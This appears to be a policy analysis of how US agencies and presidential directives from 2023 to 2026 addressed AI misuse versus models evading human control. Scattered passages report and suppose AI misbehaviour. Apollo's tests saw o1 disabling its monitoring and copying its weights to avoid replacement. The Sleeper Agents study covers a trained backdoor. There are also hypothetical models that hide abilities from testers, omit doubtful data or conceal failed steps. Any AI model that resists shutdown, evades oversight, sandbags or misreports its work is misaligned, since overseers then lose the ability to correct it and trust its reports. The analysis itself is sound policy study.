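The part of the order on safety and security assigned far more work on misuse than on models' own behavior. It gave several agencies detailed tasks, with deadlines, to address the risk of people misusing AI to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with a particular focus on biological ones. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for hacking.

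| Risk | Wording | Work assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and other weapons | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | A Homeland Security evaluation, a study by the National Academies, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and Energy Department testing tools |
| Cyberattacks | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | NIST benchmarks, proposed reporting rules for cloud companies, and pilot projects that use AI to find flaws in government software |
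| Evading human control | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" | None specific to this risk |
| Self-replication | "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" | Companies report any tests they have run; no agency task |

The section on models with publicly available weights has the same emphasis. It covers people who modify such models or remove their safeguards, but not how the models might behave on their own once nobody could recall them.

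The order's instructions to NIST mainly emphasized misuse, though Mowshowitz slightly overstated this in saying the emphasis was "entirely" on it. The order told NIST to focus its benchmarks on harmful capabilities "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", but it set no such focus for the red-teaming guidelines, and its definition of red-teaming includes undesirable behavior by the system. NIST could therefore cover deception and loss of control but was not required to.

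### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the president's authority. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* noted that presidents had traditionally used the Defense Production Act in national defense emergencies. One of the newspaper's columnists called it unconstitutional for agencies to regulate private companies through the order, because making law is Congress's job. In January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were working to undermine the reporting requirement, according to *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), AllSides' summary of a Politico report. The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the Act. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the reporting requirement,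 wished that presidents would stop invoking the Act.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that Congress had failed to agree on legislation, which left the administration with only its executive powers. This practical reason explains the choice but does not answer the constitutional complaint. The better answer is that demanding information is a mild use of a law written to let presidents direct factories, and that the law defines national defense broadly.

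Other critics attacked the computing threshold. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that a fixed number would soon look as silly as a legal limit on the size of spreadsheets. He suspected that the leading companies had suggested numbers that would not hinder their own plans. The patent lawyer Michael Borella (2023) expected many organizations to become able to reach the cluster threshold, because the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every few years. He also reported that the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought rules based on model size would stifle innovation and favor established companies. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, signed a letter to Biden with executives and investors, similarly warning about a few rich companies dominating AI.

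Scharre replied that the drafters had foreseen the problem and had told the secretary of commerce to update the thresholds regularly. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz dismissed much of the alarm as a response to "very mild reporting requirements" on a few giant companies. The complaint about favoring big companies was weak in 2023, since only they could afford to cross the threshold. It would have become stronger if the threshold had stayed the same while computing costs fell.

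Narayanan and his co-authors doubted that a computing threshold could predict how dangerous any single model would be, but they thought the reports might give the government a better picture of the overall risks. They and Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models just under the threshold to avoid reporting.

Sinofsky also objected to the three example risks. He compared the wording to the language that officials had once used to restrict encryption, and argued that existing models and the internet already did all of these things. The objection has force if the control clause is about users evading control, since the internet helps people hide from the authorities. But if the clause is about models evading control, he was dismissing a danger that the internet had never posed, because a website does not deceive the people who run it.

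The order could also be criticized for doing too little. Mowshowitz noted that a reader might reasonably fear that it achieved nothing by itself and that people would mistake it for real action and neglect other measures, but he thought anyone concerned about extinction should be glad of it. CSIS asked how the government would enforce it. Narayanan and his co-authors were relieved that the order had no licensing system but criticized it for not requiring public disclosure about models. They also doubted that agencies had the money and expertise for all their new tasks. They wrote that compliance with a 2020 order, which only told agencies to publish lists of how they used AI, was "highly uneven and inadequate" three years later.

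## What agencies did under the 2023 order

The executive order gave no agency a task specific to models evading human control, so the clause's effect depended on how officials interpreted it while doing other work. The Commerce Department did most of that work. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, collected the reports from companies. NIST wrote technical guidance and housed a new safety institute. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, studied models that anyone can download. Between July and September 2024, all three copied the clause into official documents. They disagreed about its meaning, and none published a test of whether a model could do what the clause describes.

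### What companies had to report

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the information the order required companies to report. The answers are secret because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. BIS later described the survey but did not give its findings or the number of companies.

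In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the survey a permanent requirement. Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Owners of large computing clusters would have had the same duty, but BIS raised the network speed at which a cluster counted from 100 gigabits per second to 300. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

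BIS copied the clause on evading human control word for word into the rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But it left the subject out of the four topics its questions had to cover. Three came from the order (training, weights and red-team results), and the fourth was "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. Under the fourth, BIS could have asked whether a model had deceived its testers, but the rule would not have required it to. Like the order, the rule would have required companies to report tests but not to run any.

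BIS mentioned self-replication only in the explanation that precedes the rule. It wrote there that it needed the results of any tests in the order's four interim areas, including self-replication, because the defense industry had to prepare for "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" who might use the models to threaten the country. BIS thus treated a model's ability to copy itself as a danger because hostile people might use it.

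BIS separately warned that military products containing the models might behave unpredictably and cause accidents that injure or kill people. This is a concern about malfunction, and BIS wanted information on reliability to address it. In its press release, BIS also emphasized reliability, resistance to cyberattack and the risk of misuse by adversaries.

The rule's legal basis helps explain this emphasis. The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support the national defense, so BIS had to tie its questions to the defense industry's needs. A question about loss of control fits that purpose less obviously than one about cyberattacks. BIS could still have defended it on the grounds that an army needs models that don't deceive their operators.

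The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order, and the proposal went no further.

### A safety institute with $10 million

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on 1 November 2023, while Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety. Biden had signed the order two days earlier, but it did not call for such an institute. The Commerce Department put AISI inside NIST, so it could test models and publish advice but had no power to regulate companies. AISI's strategy, published in May 2024, was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and coordinate with other institutions, including its counterparts abroad. NIST also recruited more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to a consortium to support AISI.

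Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became AISI's director in February 2024. In April the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano AISI's head of AI safety. Christiano was one of the best-known researchers on misalignment and had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested an early version of GPT-4 for self-replication. But the department said his job would be to test advanced models for abilities that mattered to national security.

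AISI had a small staff and little money. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in the 2024 budget year, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million. The administration asked for almost $50 million for 2025, but Congress had passed only stopgap funding by the time Biden left office.

### Speculative risks and the generative AI profile

The order told NIST to extend its 2023 risk framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published the result, known as AI 600-1 or the generative AI profile, in July 2024 as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile describes 12 risks, including easier access to weapons information, confidently stated falsehoods, copyright infringement and electricity use. None of them concerns a model that evades human control, copies itself or pursues the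 wrong goal.

NIST wrote that the profile covers risks for which empirical evidence already existed, and that it did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It added that later updates might include more risks. The working group of outside experts that advised NIST also covered only governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and ways of tracing where content came from.

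The public draft of the profile, which NIST released in April 2024, had gone further. Its entry on "Human-AI Configuration" included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The second phrase is close to the order's wording and refers to deception by the AI system itself. NIST also wrote that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards, so that it would not operate as intended.

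As an example of deception, the draft cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Anthropic and outside researchers. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was given as 2024. The deceptive behavior persisted through standard safety training. The experiment shows that a developer might fail to fix a deceptive model with the usual methods. It does not show that a model would learn to deceive on its own, because the researchers trained the deception in on purpose.

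By July NIST had removed this material from the entry. The final version of the entry covers people who trust AI too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it. NIST still mentioned deception in its discussion of fabricated answers, noting that a model might falsely claim to be human and that researchers were only beginning to study how models deceive people.

NIST's evidence standard justifies only some of these cuts. In 2024 nobody had seen a model escape its developers' control, so NIST could reasonably call that risk speculative. But researchers had published many examples of misspecified goals in working systems, and the problem had appeared in the government's own 2016 research plan. A short entry on misspecified goals would have met the standard.

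A footnote in the final profile shows the same gap. NIST suggested sorting its 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse and harm to society, a scheme it took partly from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Britain published in May 2024. That report discussed loss of control as a kind of malfunction. NIST's malfunctions include fabricated answers, bias and leaks of private data, but not loss of control.

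### Draft guidance on misuse

On the same day in July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first major guidance for the companies that build the largest models, a draft titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and known as AI 800-1. The draft responds to the order's instruction to write guidelines for red-teaming such models and managing their risks, but it covers only the risk that people will deliberately misuse them.

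The method begins with what AISI calls threat profiles, in which a company names a type of attacker, the model ability that attacker would need, and the harm they could do with it. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses a model's skill at finding software flaws to shut down a hospital. Before training the model, the company estimates how well it will perform. It also decides what level of risk would be unacceptable, protects the weights from theft, and measures the finished model's abilities. Red teams, preferably independent, try to get around the model's safeguards. The company should release the model only if the remaining risk is within its limit, then watch for misuse and publish what it found.

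AISI quoted the order's definition in a footnote, including the clause on evading human control. In the main text, one of its examples of how people could misuse a model was to "aid deception and obfuscation", which comes almost directly from that clause. But in AISI's example a person does the deceiving and the model only helps, which is the user reading of the clause.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft (2025), published under the same title days before Biden left office, removed deception from the list of examples and added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. AISI also stated in a footnote that the guidance did not cover "accidental AI harms to public safety", which would include most harm from a misaligned model. It still quoted the order's clause in another footnote.

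Some of AISI's advice on preventing theft would also obstruct a misaligned model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. AISI recommended controls that stop anyone from copying large amounts of data out of a company's network, and limits on which employees can access the model weights. In the first draft, AISI also advised companies to adjust or halt development until they had the risk of theft under control.

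Other parts depend on assumptions that a misaligned model could break. A threat profile needs a human attacker with motives and resources, so a company following the method has no obvious place to record the risk that a model causes harm unprompted. The tests also assume that a model will perform as well as it can when asked, so a model that hid its abilities would look safe. AISI did warn testers that they might underestimate a model's abilities, but its concern was that results on an easier or safer substitute task might not predict performance on the dangerous one.

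This narrow scope also mattered for company reports. Red-team reports were to cover the order's four interim areas, which included self-replication, until NIST finished its guidance, and then follow that guidance instead. If NIST had finished AI 800-1 as drafted, the permanent guidance would have been narrower on this point than the temporary list. BIS would have reduced the effect by continuing to ask for results in all four areas.

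### NTIA's reading of the clause

Days after AISI published its first draft, NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department, interpreted the clause in the opposite way. The order had asked NTIA to study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments, quotes the order's definition in its glossary. In a footnote, NTIA explained that the clause is about an "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems themselves might escape human control, perhaps by deceiving people, hiding what they do or copying themselves. It added that harm from loss of control would probably require systems with greater abilities than any then known, along with wider permissions and more resources.

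NTIA describes evasion by the AI system itself, while AISI's draft describes a person using the model to deceive. NTIA's footnote is the clearest official interpretation of the clause, but it had no legal effect on other agencies. Like NIST, NTIA called the risk speculative.

Loss of control matters especially for open-weight models because a developer can't take back published weights, or see or stop the copies people run on their own computers. If such a model turned out to be able to evade human control, nobody could recall every copy. NTIA noted that published weights can't be recalled but did not apply this point to models that evade control.

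NTIA decided that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. Its *Recommendations* chapter proposed that the government keep a list of possible dangers, including unlikely ones, each with an early warning sign, a threshold and a set of possible responses. In a hypothetical example for loss of control, officials could track how often the best closed models managed to copy themselves to another computer in tests. If the success rate passed an agreed level, they could consider restricting the release of weights for models of similar ability. The method suits this risk well because closed models usually gain an ability before open ones do.

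NTIA recommended research into whether models increase biological and cyber dangers, and into "risks of human deception". It did not specify whether the phrase meant people using AI to fool others, as with faked videos, or AI systems fooling the people in charge of them.

NTIA suggested in a legal footnote that a restriction based on a model's "demonstrated capability to evade human control" would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expressive activity, because regulating what a model does raises fewer constitutional free speech problems. NTIA had therefore considered evading human control as a possible ground for regulation, even though it saw no evidence yet that would justify using it.

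NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks from these models. It put much of its hope in AISI, which planned to test leading models before and after release.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company agreed to give AISI access to major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The agreements were voluntary and gave AISI no power to delay a release. AISI planned to give the companies feedback together with the UK AI Safety Institute. The two institutes had agreed in April to develop tests jointly.

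The two institutes published joint results for two models. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published their report on 19 November. Their report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version. Both reports cover biology, cyber abilities, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covers safeguards, meaning how well the model refused dangerous requests.

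Testers asked the models questions and gave them tasks to complete as agents, using software tools in a virtual environment. They compared the scores with those of other recent models. For its cyber test, AISI used 40 publicly available hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system or crack a code to find hidden text. For AI development, it asked the models to improve machine learning programs for tasks such as classifying images, and scored the improvement from zero to 100, where 100 was the best human result.

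| AISI test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (of 40) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Average improvement to machine learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

In the hacking tests, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference too small to mean much. The o1 model solved 18, which is a clearer advance. On the British institute's own software engineering tasks, Sonnet scored 66 percent and the best comparison model scored 64 percent, also a small difference. When testers tried publicly known tricks for getting Sonnet to ignore its safeguards, most of them worked. The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources. More recent models have made all these scores obsolete.

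Neither report describes a test of deception, such as whether the model would mislead its developers or hide something from its overseers. The safeguard tests measured whether a user could get the model to misbehave. The agent tasks measured one part of autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without help, which a system would need to copy itself or escape supervision. But an agent that follows instructions well may have no tendency to disobey them, so the tests provide little evidence about loss of control.

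OpenAI had arranged separate tests for this. Its system card for o1, published with the model in December 2024, includes results from Apollo Research, a London group that studies deceptive AI. Apollo gave models a goal, along with documents showing that their developers intended to interfere with it. When o1 read that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued the goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of runs. It tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights over a new model in 2 percent of runs when it read that the new model would replace it.

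Apollo built these situations to provoke such behavior and did not think o1 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Even so, the results are much closer to "the evasion of human control or oversight" than anything in the government's reports.

### Why misuse came first

The priority given to misuse came partly from the order itself, which steered NIST's benchmarks toward cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST added another reason, lack of evidence, when it excluded speculative risks from the profile. AISI wrote in its first draft that accurate measurement helps show which potential harms are realistic and which precautions they justify. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies to test models for national security dangers involving weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

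This order of work made practical sense. Criminals and hostile governments already existed, and officials had decades of experience with the kinds of weapons and cyberattacks that AI might help these groups develop. Testers could ask a model hacking questions and check the answers, but they had no accepted way to measure whether a model was hiding its intentions. The institute also had only $10 million, so it had to choose which risks to work on first.

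AISI could also argue that other guidance covered the risks beyond misuse. In both drafts, it advised companies to manage those risks with the help of other documents, including NIST's risk framework and the generative AI profile. That argument holds for bias and privacy, which the profile covers, but not for loss of control. The profile excluded loss of control as speculative, and the framework assumed an operator could always switch a system off.

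NTIA identified a further weakness in the argument from evidence when it discussed open-weight models. It warned that, without better research and monitoring, evidence that could justify intervention might appear only after someone had already developed or released a dangerous model. Agencies that study only the risks for which evidence exists are unlikely to produce the first evidence of a new one. This problem is more serious for loss of control than for most risks, because by definition people could no longer correct their mistake.

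AISI could have done a modest amount of work in 2024 on whether models could evade human control. Apollo, a small private group, tested o1 for this, and Christiano's former organization had tested GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023. AISI could have run similar tests on the models it received or asked companies for their own results. This would not have reduced its work on misuse by much, since both could have used the same staff, computers and access to unreleased models.

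## The 2024 national security memorandum and its 2026 replacement

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It gave AISI, which was still writing guidance on misuse, a testing task that also concerned what models might do by themselves. Biden had ordered the memorandum's preparation in his 2023 executive order. It gives instructions to the defense, intelligence and foreign policy agencies and to the Commerce and Energy departments, and it has a classified annex. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office but left NSM-25 in force for more than 16 months, until he replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026.

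### Risks from the models in NSM-25

The public text does not mention loss of control, deception or self-replication, but several passages concern harm that no user intends, or are broad enough to cover it.

| Part of NSM-25 | Wording | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Opening policy | "Harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" | Nothing |
| Introduction to risk management | Risks "stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents" | Nothing |
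| AISI's permanent testing role | "system autonomy", in a list with cyber, biological and chemical risks | A lasting ability to test companies' models before release, with their consent |
| AISI's first tests | Abilities to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and to "automate development and deployment of other models" | Tests of at least two models within 180 days |
| Research | "AI safety and trustworthiness" | Priority at eight agencies, with no deadline |
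| Agencies' own use of AI | "unintended risks to human life or property", poor performance and other failures | Monitoring and mitigation by department heads |
| Contractors' systems | "risks related to safety, security, and trustworthiness" | Procedures for sharing warnings among defense and intelligence agencies |
| Definition of AI safety | "failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models" | Nothing by itself |

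The definition of AI safety covers misalignment, since a model that pursues the wrong goal is showing unintended behavior. NSM-25 also indirectly includes the clause on evading human control, because it adopts the 2023 order's definitions, including the one for a dual-use foundation model. If AISI or another agency found that such a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and recommend precautions, which the developer did not have to take.

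In the most specific of these passages, Biden told AISI to test whether two models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building and release of other models with such abilities.

"Autonomously" describes how the model acts but not whether anyone told it to cause harm. A criminal could tell an agent to steal from a bank's customers and leave it to work unsupervised, or an agent could attack a company when nobody had asked it to. As with the 2023 order's control clause, the two cases need different tests. The memorandum refers to "capabilities", so AISI could have completed its task without checking for unprompted attacks.

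The 2023 order had no equivalent to the phrase about building other models. People can normally end the danger from a model by deleting it, but that is not enough if the model has already trained or launched others, which its supervisors may not know about. Self-replication is the simplest case, since a copy has the same abilities as the original. The 2024 wording also covers a model that trains a different and possibly better one. This is close to the "recursive self-improvement" of the 2016 research plan, although the 2016 task force was thinking of software that rewrites itself.

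AISI only had to "pursue" these tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so a refusal by companies would have excused it. By the same date, it also had to write guidance for companies. The required topics included weapons, hacking, harassment and impersonation, but not autonomy. AISI was therefore supposed to test companies' models for autonomous behavior but did not have to tell companies how to test for it themselves.

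NSM-25 directed eight agencies, including the Defense Department, NSF and NSA, to prioritize research on AI safety, which "may include" interpretability and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification). It also directed them to prioritize the security, robustness and reliability of AI systems. It set no budget or deliverables for this work, all of which was subject to the availability of appropriations.

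### Deadlines after the change of president

Biden's officials had 88 days to carry out the memorandum before Trump took office, and the deadlines for testing models all came later. The earliest, for NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified testing abilities, was 21 February 2025. AISI's 180-day deadline was 22 April 2025.

| Task | Deadline | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tests of two models | 22 April 2025 | Joint reports with the UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both in 2024 |
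| AISI guidance for companies | 22 April 2025 | A second draft, on misuse, in January 2025 |
| NSA's ability to test models for hacking | 21 February 2025 | None required, as the tests are classified |
| First Energy Department evaluation of a model's nuclear risks | 22 April 2025 | None required; findings were to go to the president |
| AISI report on its findings | 21 July 2025 | None required; the report was to go to the president |
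| Framework for agencies' own use of AI | None | Published with the memorandum |
| Department guidance on AI in national security systems | 22 April 2025 | A Homeland Security directive of January 2025 fits the description |
| Safety research | None | No particular product required |

The two joint reports are the best evidence of a response to the testing task, but it is unclear how much the memorandum influenced them. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed, so its tests cannot have resulted from his instruction. AISI also already had agreements to test both companies' models. Only the o1 tests could have been a response, and they covered only part of the task. AISI tested how well o1 could improve machine learning programs, which is related to automating model development, but the published report describes no test of whether the model would do anything malicious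 by itself.

The Homeland Security directive of 15 January 2025 is also a loose match. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, it covers all of the department's AI, including AI in national security systems, so officials may have written it mainly to meet rules for civilian agencies.

Under Biden's memorandum, AISI was to report to the president each year on which models it had assessed, whether they needed precautions and whether the testing methods were adequate. These reports would show whether anyone had tested for autonomous behavior, but the memorandum did not require AISI to publish them, so there may be results the public will never see. AISI had become CAISI by the time the first report was due.

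### The companion framework on agencies' own use

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covers AI that agencies use as part of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, but not what companies build or sell to others. As the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains, the framework regulates three categories of use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel.

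Most of the prohibitions protect people from the government. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, for example, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if trained people oversee the estimates and the AI has been rigorously tested.

High-impact uses are allowed with safeguards. One of them comes close to the dangers in the 2016 plan. It is the government's operation of its own malicious software designed to let AI "automatically and without human oversight write or rewrite code" in ways that risk unintended operation, to spread by itself, or to damage critical infrastructure. Biden's administration set the conditions for agencies to use such software on the same day that he asked AISI to test whether companies' models could carry out malicious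 behavior autonomously.

Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to apply minimum practices to high-impact uses. They had to assess how a system might fail, test it in realistic conditions and arrange an independent evaluation where practicable. If testing could not confirm that a system would work as intended with its risks reduced, they were not to use it. After deployment they had to monitor the system, train its operators and guard against overreliance.

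A chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices, but not the prohibitions, for up to a year at a time if following the practice would make a system less safe or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and larger departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

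### Humans in nuclear decisions

One prohibition bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing," the rule also covers the people who assess warnings and brief the president.

Breaking Defense (2024) described provisions of this kind as meant to keep human beings in control of AI, but they do so only in a limited sense. Keeping a human in a decision means that a person must make or approve it before it takes effect. This does not ensure that people can see what a model is doing, correct it and stop it, which is what keeping a model under control means. People can also have that control over a model without making or approving its decisions.

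Suppose a warning center uses a model to combine satellite and radar data into a summary for the officers who brief the president. During training, people rated confident summaries higher, so the model learned to leave out readings that cast doubt on its conclusion. An officer approves every summary and the president makes the decision, but nobody corrects the model because nobody knows what it omits. The officers could therefore approve a false alarm in good faith.

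A gun on a warship may shoot down incoming missiles too fast for sailors to approve each shot. But the captain decides when to turn the gun on and what area it covers, and can turn it off. If it works as designed, the crew controls it better than the officers control the model in the warning center.

A human in the loop is still a valuable protection in nuclear decisions, where one mistake could be catastrophic and there is some time to question a machine's output. The framework also reduces the danger in the warning center example by requiring tests, monitoring and training against overreliance. These measures would probably reveal a model that leaves out data in an obvious way, but they are weaker against one that behaves well whenever it is tested.

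The nuclear rule has another gap, because the framework only bars agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do something on the prohibited list. If an agency adopted a faster system to save time and left its officers ten seconds to check each summary, it could effectively remove them from the decision without intending to, and the rule would not bar this.

### "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable"

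Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. The memorandum organizes the new policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, defense and intelligence agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

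NSPM-11 defines a reliable system as one that performs as required without failure under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". It defines steerability as the ability to influence how a system works internally so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action".

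"Controllable" could refer to control over the model, the company that sells it or an enemy who interferes with it. The definition supports the first reading because it concerns monitoring and correcting the system. This applies whether the fault comes from a coding error, tampering by an enemy or a goal that the model learned by accident. Controllability is therefore almost the opposite of loss of control. Steerability is similarly close to what researchers call alignment, though the definition does not specify whose objectives the system should pursue.

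The memorandum's next sentence separately requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. That sentence covers only interference by companies and adversaries, but the memorandum's definitions show that the White House was also concerned about the models themselves.

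*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief responsible AI officer, uses the word in the sense of the definition, writing that AI must be "steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts". But he calls the ban on vendors' "kill switches" the memorandum's central demand.

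The two requirements can conflict. Suppose that months after an agency adopts a model, its developer discovers that the model sometimes hides failed steps from its users. The developer understands the model best and may be the only party able to fix it quickly, but the developer must not be able to disable or modify the system without the government's approval. Requiring approval makes sense because a company that switched off a system during a battle could get people killed. The agency then needs staff who can understand the developer's warning and act on it, and Nguyen describes the government as dependent on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate". The definition of controllability does not say who must be able to take corrective action. In practice the vendor rule moves that responsibility to the government, which is usually less able to find the fault.

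The requirement also concerns system design. A system can have a stop button and a monitoring screen and still fail to respond when someone uses them, so testing is important. Trump gave the defense secretary (acting through NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods to the White House for review. The memorandum does not state whether these must include tests of models that resist correction.

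The public text also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, perhaps because the classified annex does. The definition covers "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" and data loss, including malfunctions and attacks. It leaves out the most relevant kind of failure, in which an agent does its job extremely well while exceeding its permissions. Four months later, NIST, NSA and CISA focused their definition of a control incident on this kind of agent.

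### Updating the directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had its own policy on the control of autonomous weapons since 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that year that Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks that nobody meant to make. The causes it listed included human error, malfunctions, software errors and enemy cyberattacks. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include a learned goal that differs from the intended one.

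The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, summarized it as requiring weapons to work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to terminate their use and withstand enemy manipulation. This idea of control is much more concrete than the one in NSPM-11, because testers can check whether a drone stays inside a boundary and stops on command.

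Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The updated version must promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the annual review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Technology changes quickly enough to justify yearly reviews, but each one also gives officials a chance to weaken a safeguard that slows them down.

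Gallego worried that 90 days was too short to study how changes might lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, or let an enemy trigger such incidents on purpose. He asked for answers by 26 June. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favored a narrower revision to clarify the definitions, because people often use terms for different levels of autonomy interchangeably.

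The Pentagon blurred these terms when it defended the directive publicly. An official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can choose and attack targets with no further human intervention. A commander who activates such a weapon is responsible for it and may be able to stop it, but does not approve each attack. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because the military wants weapons that work.

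No news report of a revised directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. Meanwhile the military was preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters.

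### Ending contracts with companies

NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

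In theory, this gives the requirement for controllable systems some force. A company that repeatedly sold agencies models nobody could monitor or correct would be violating the policy and could lose its contracts. Most observers, however, connected the rule with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company had refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

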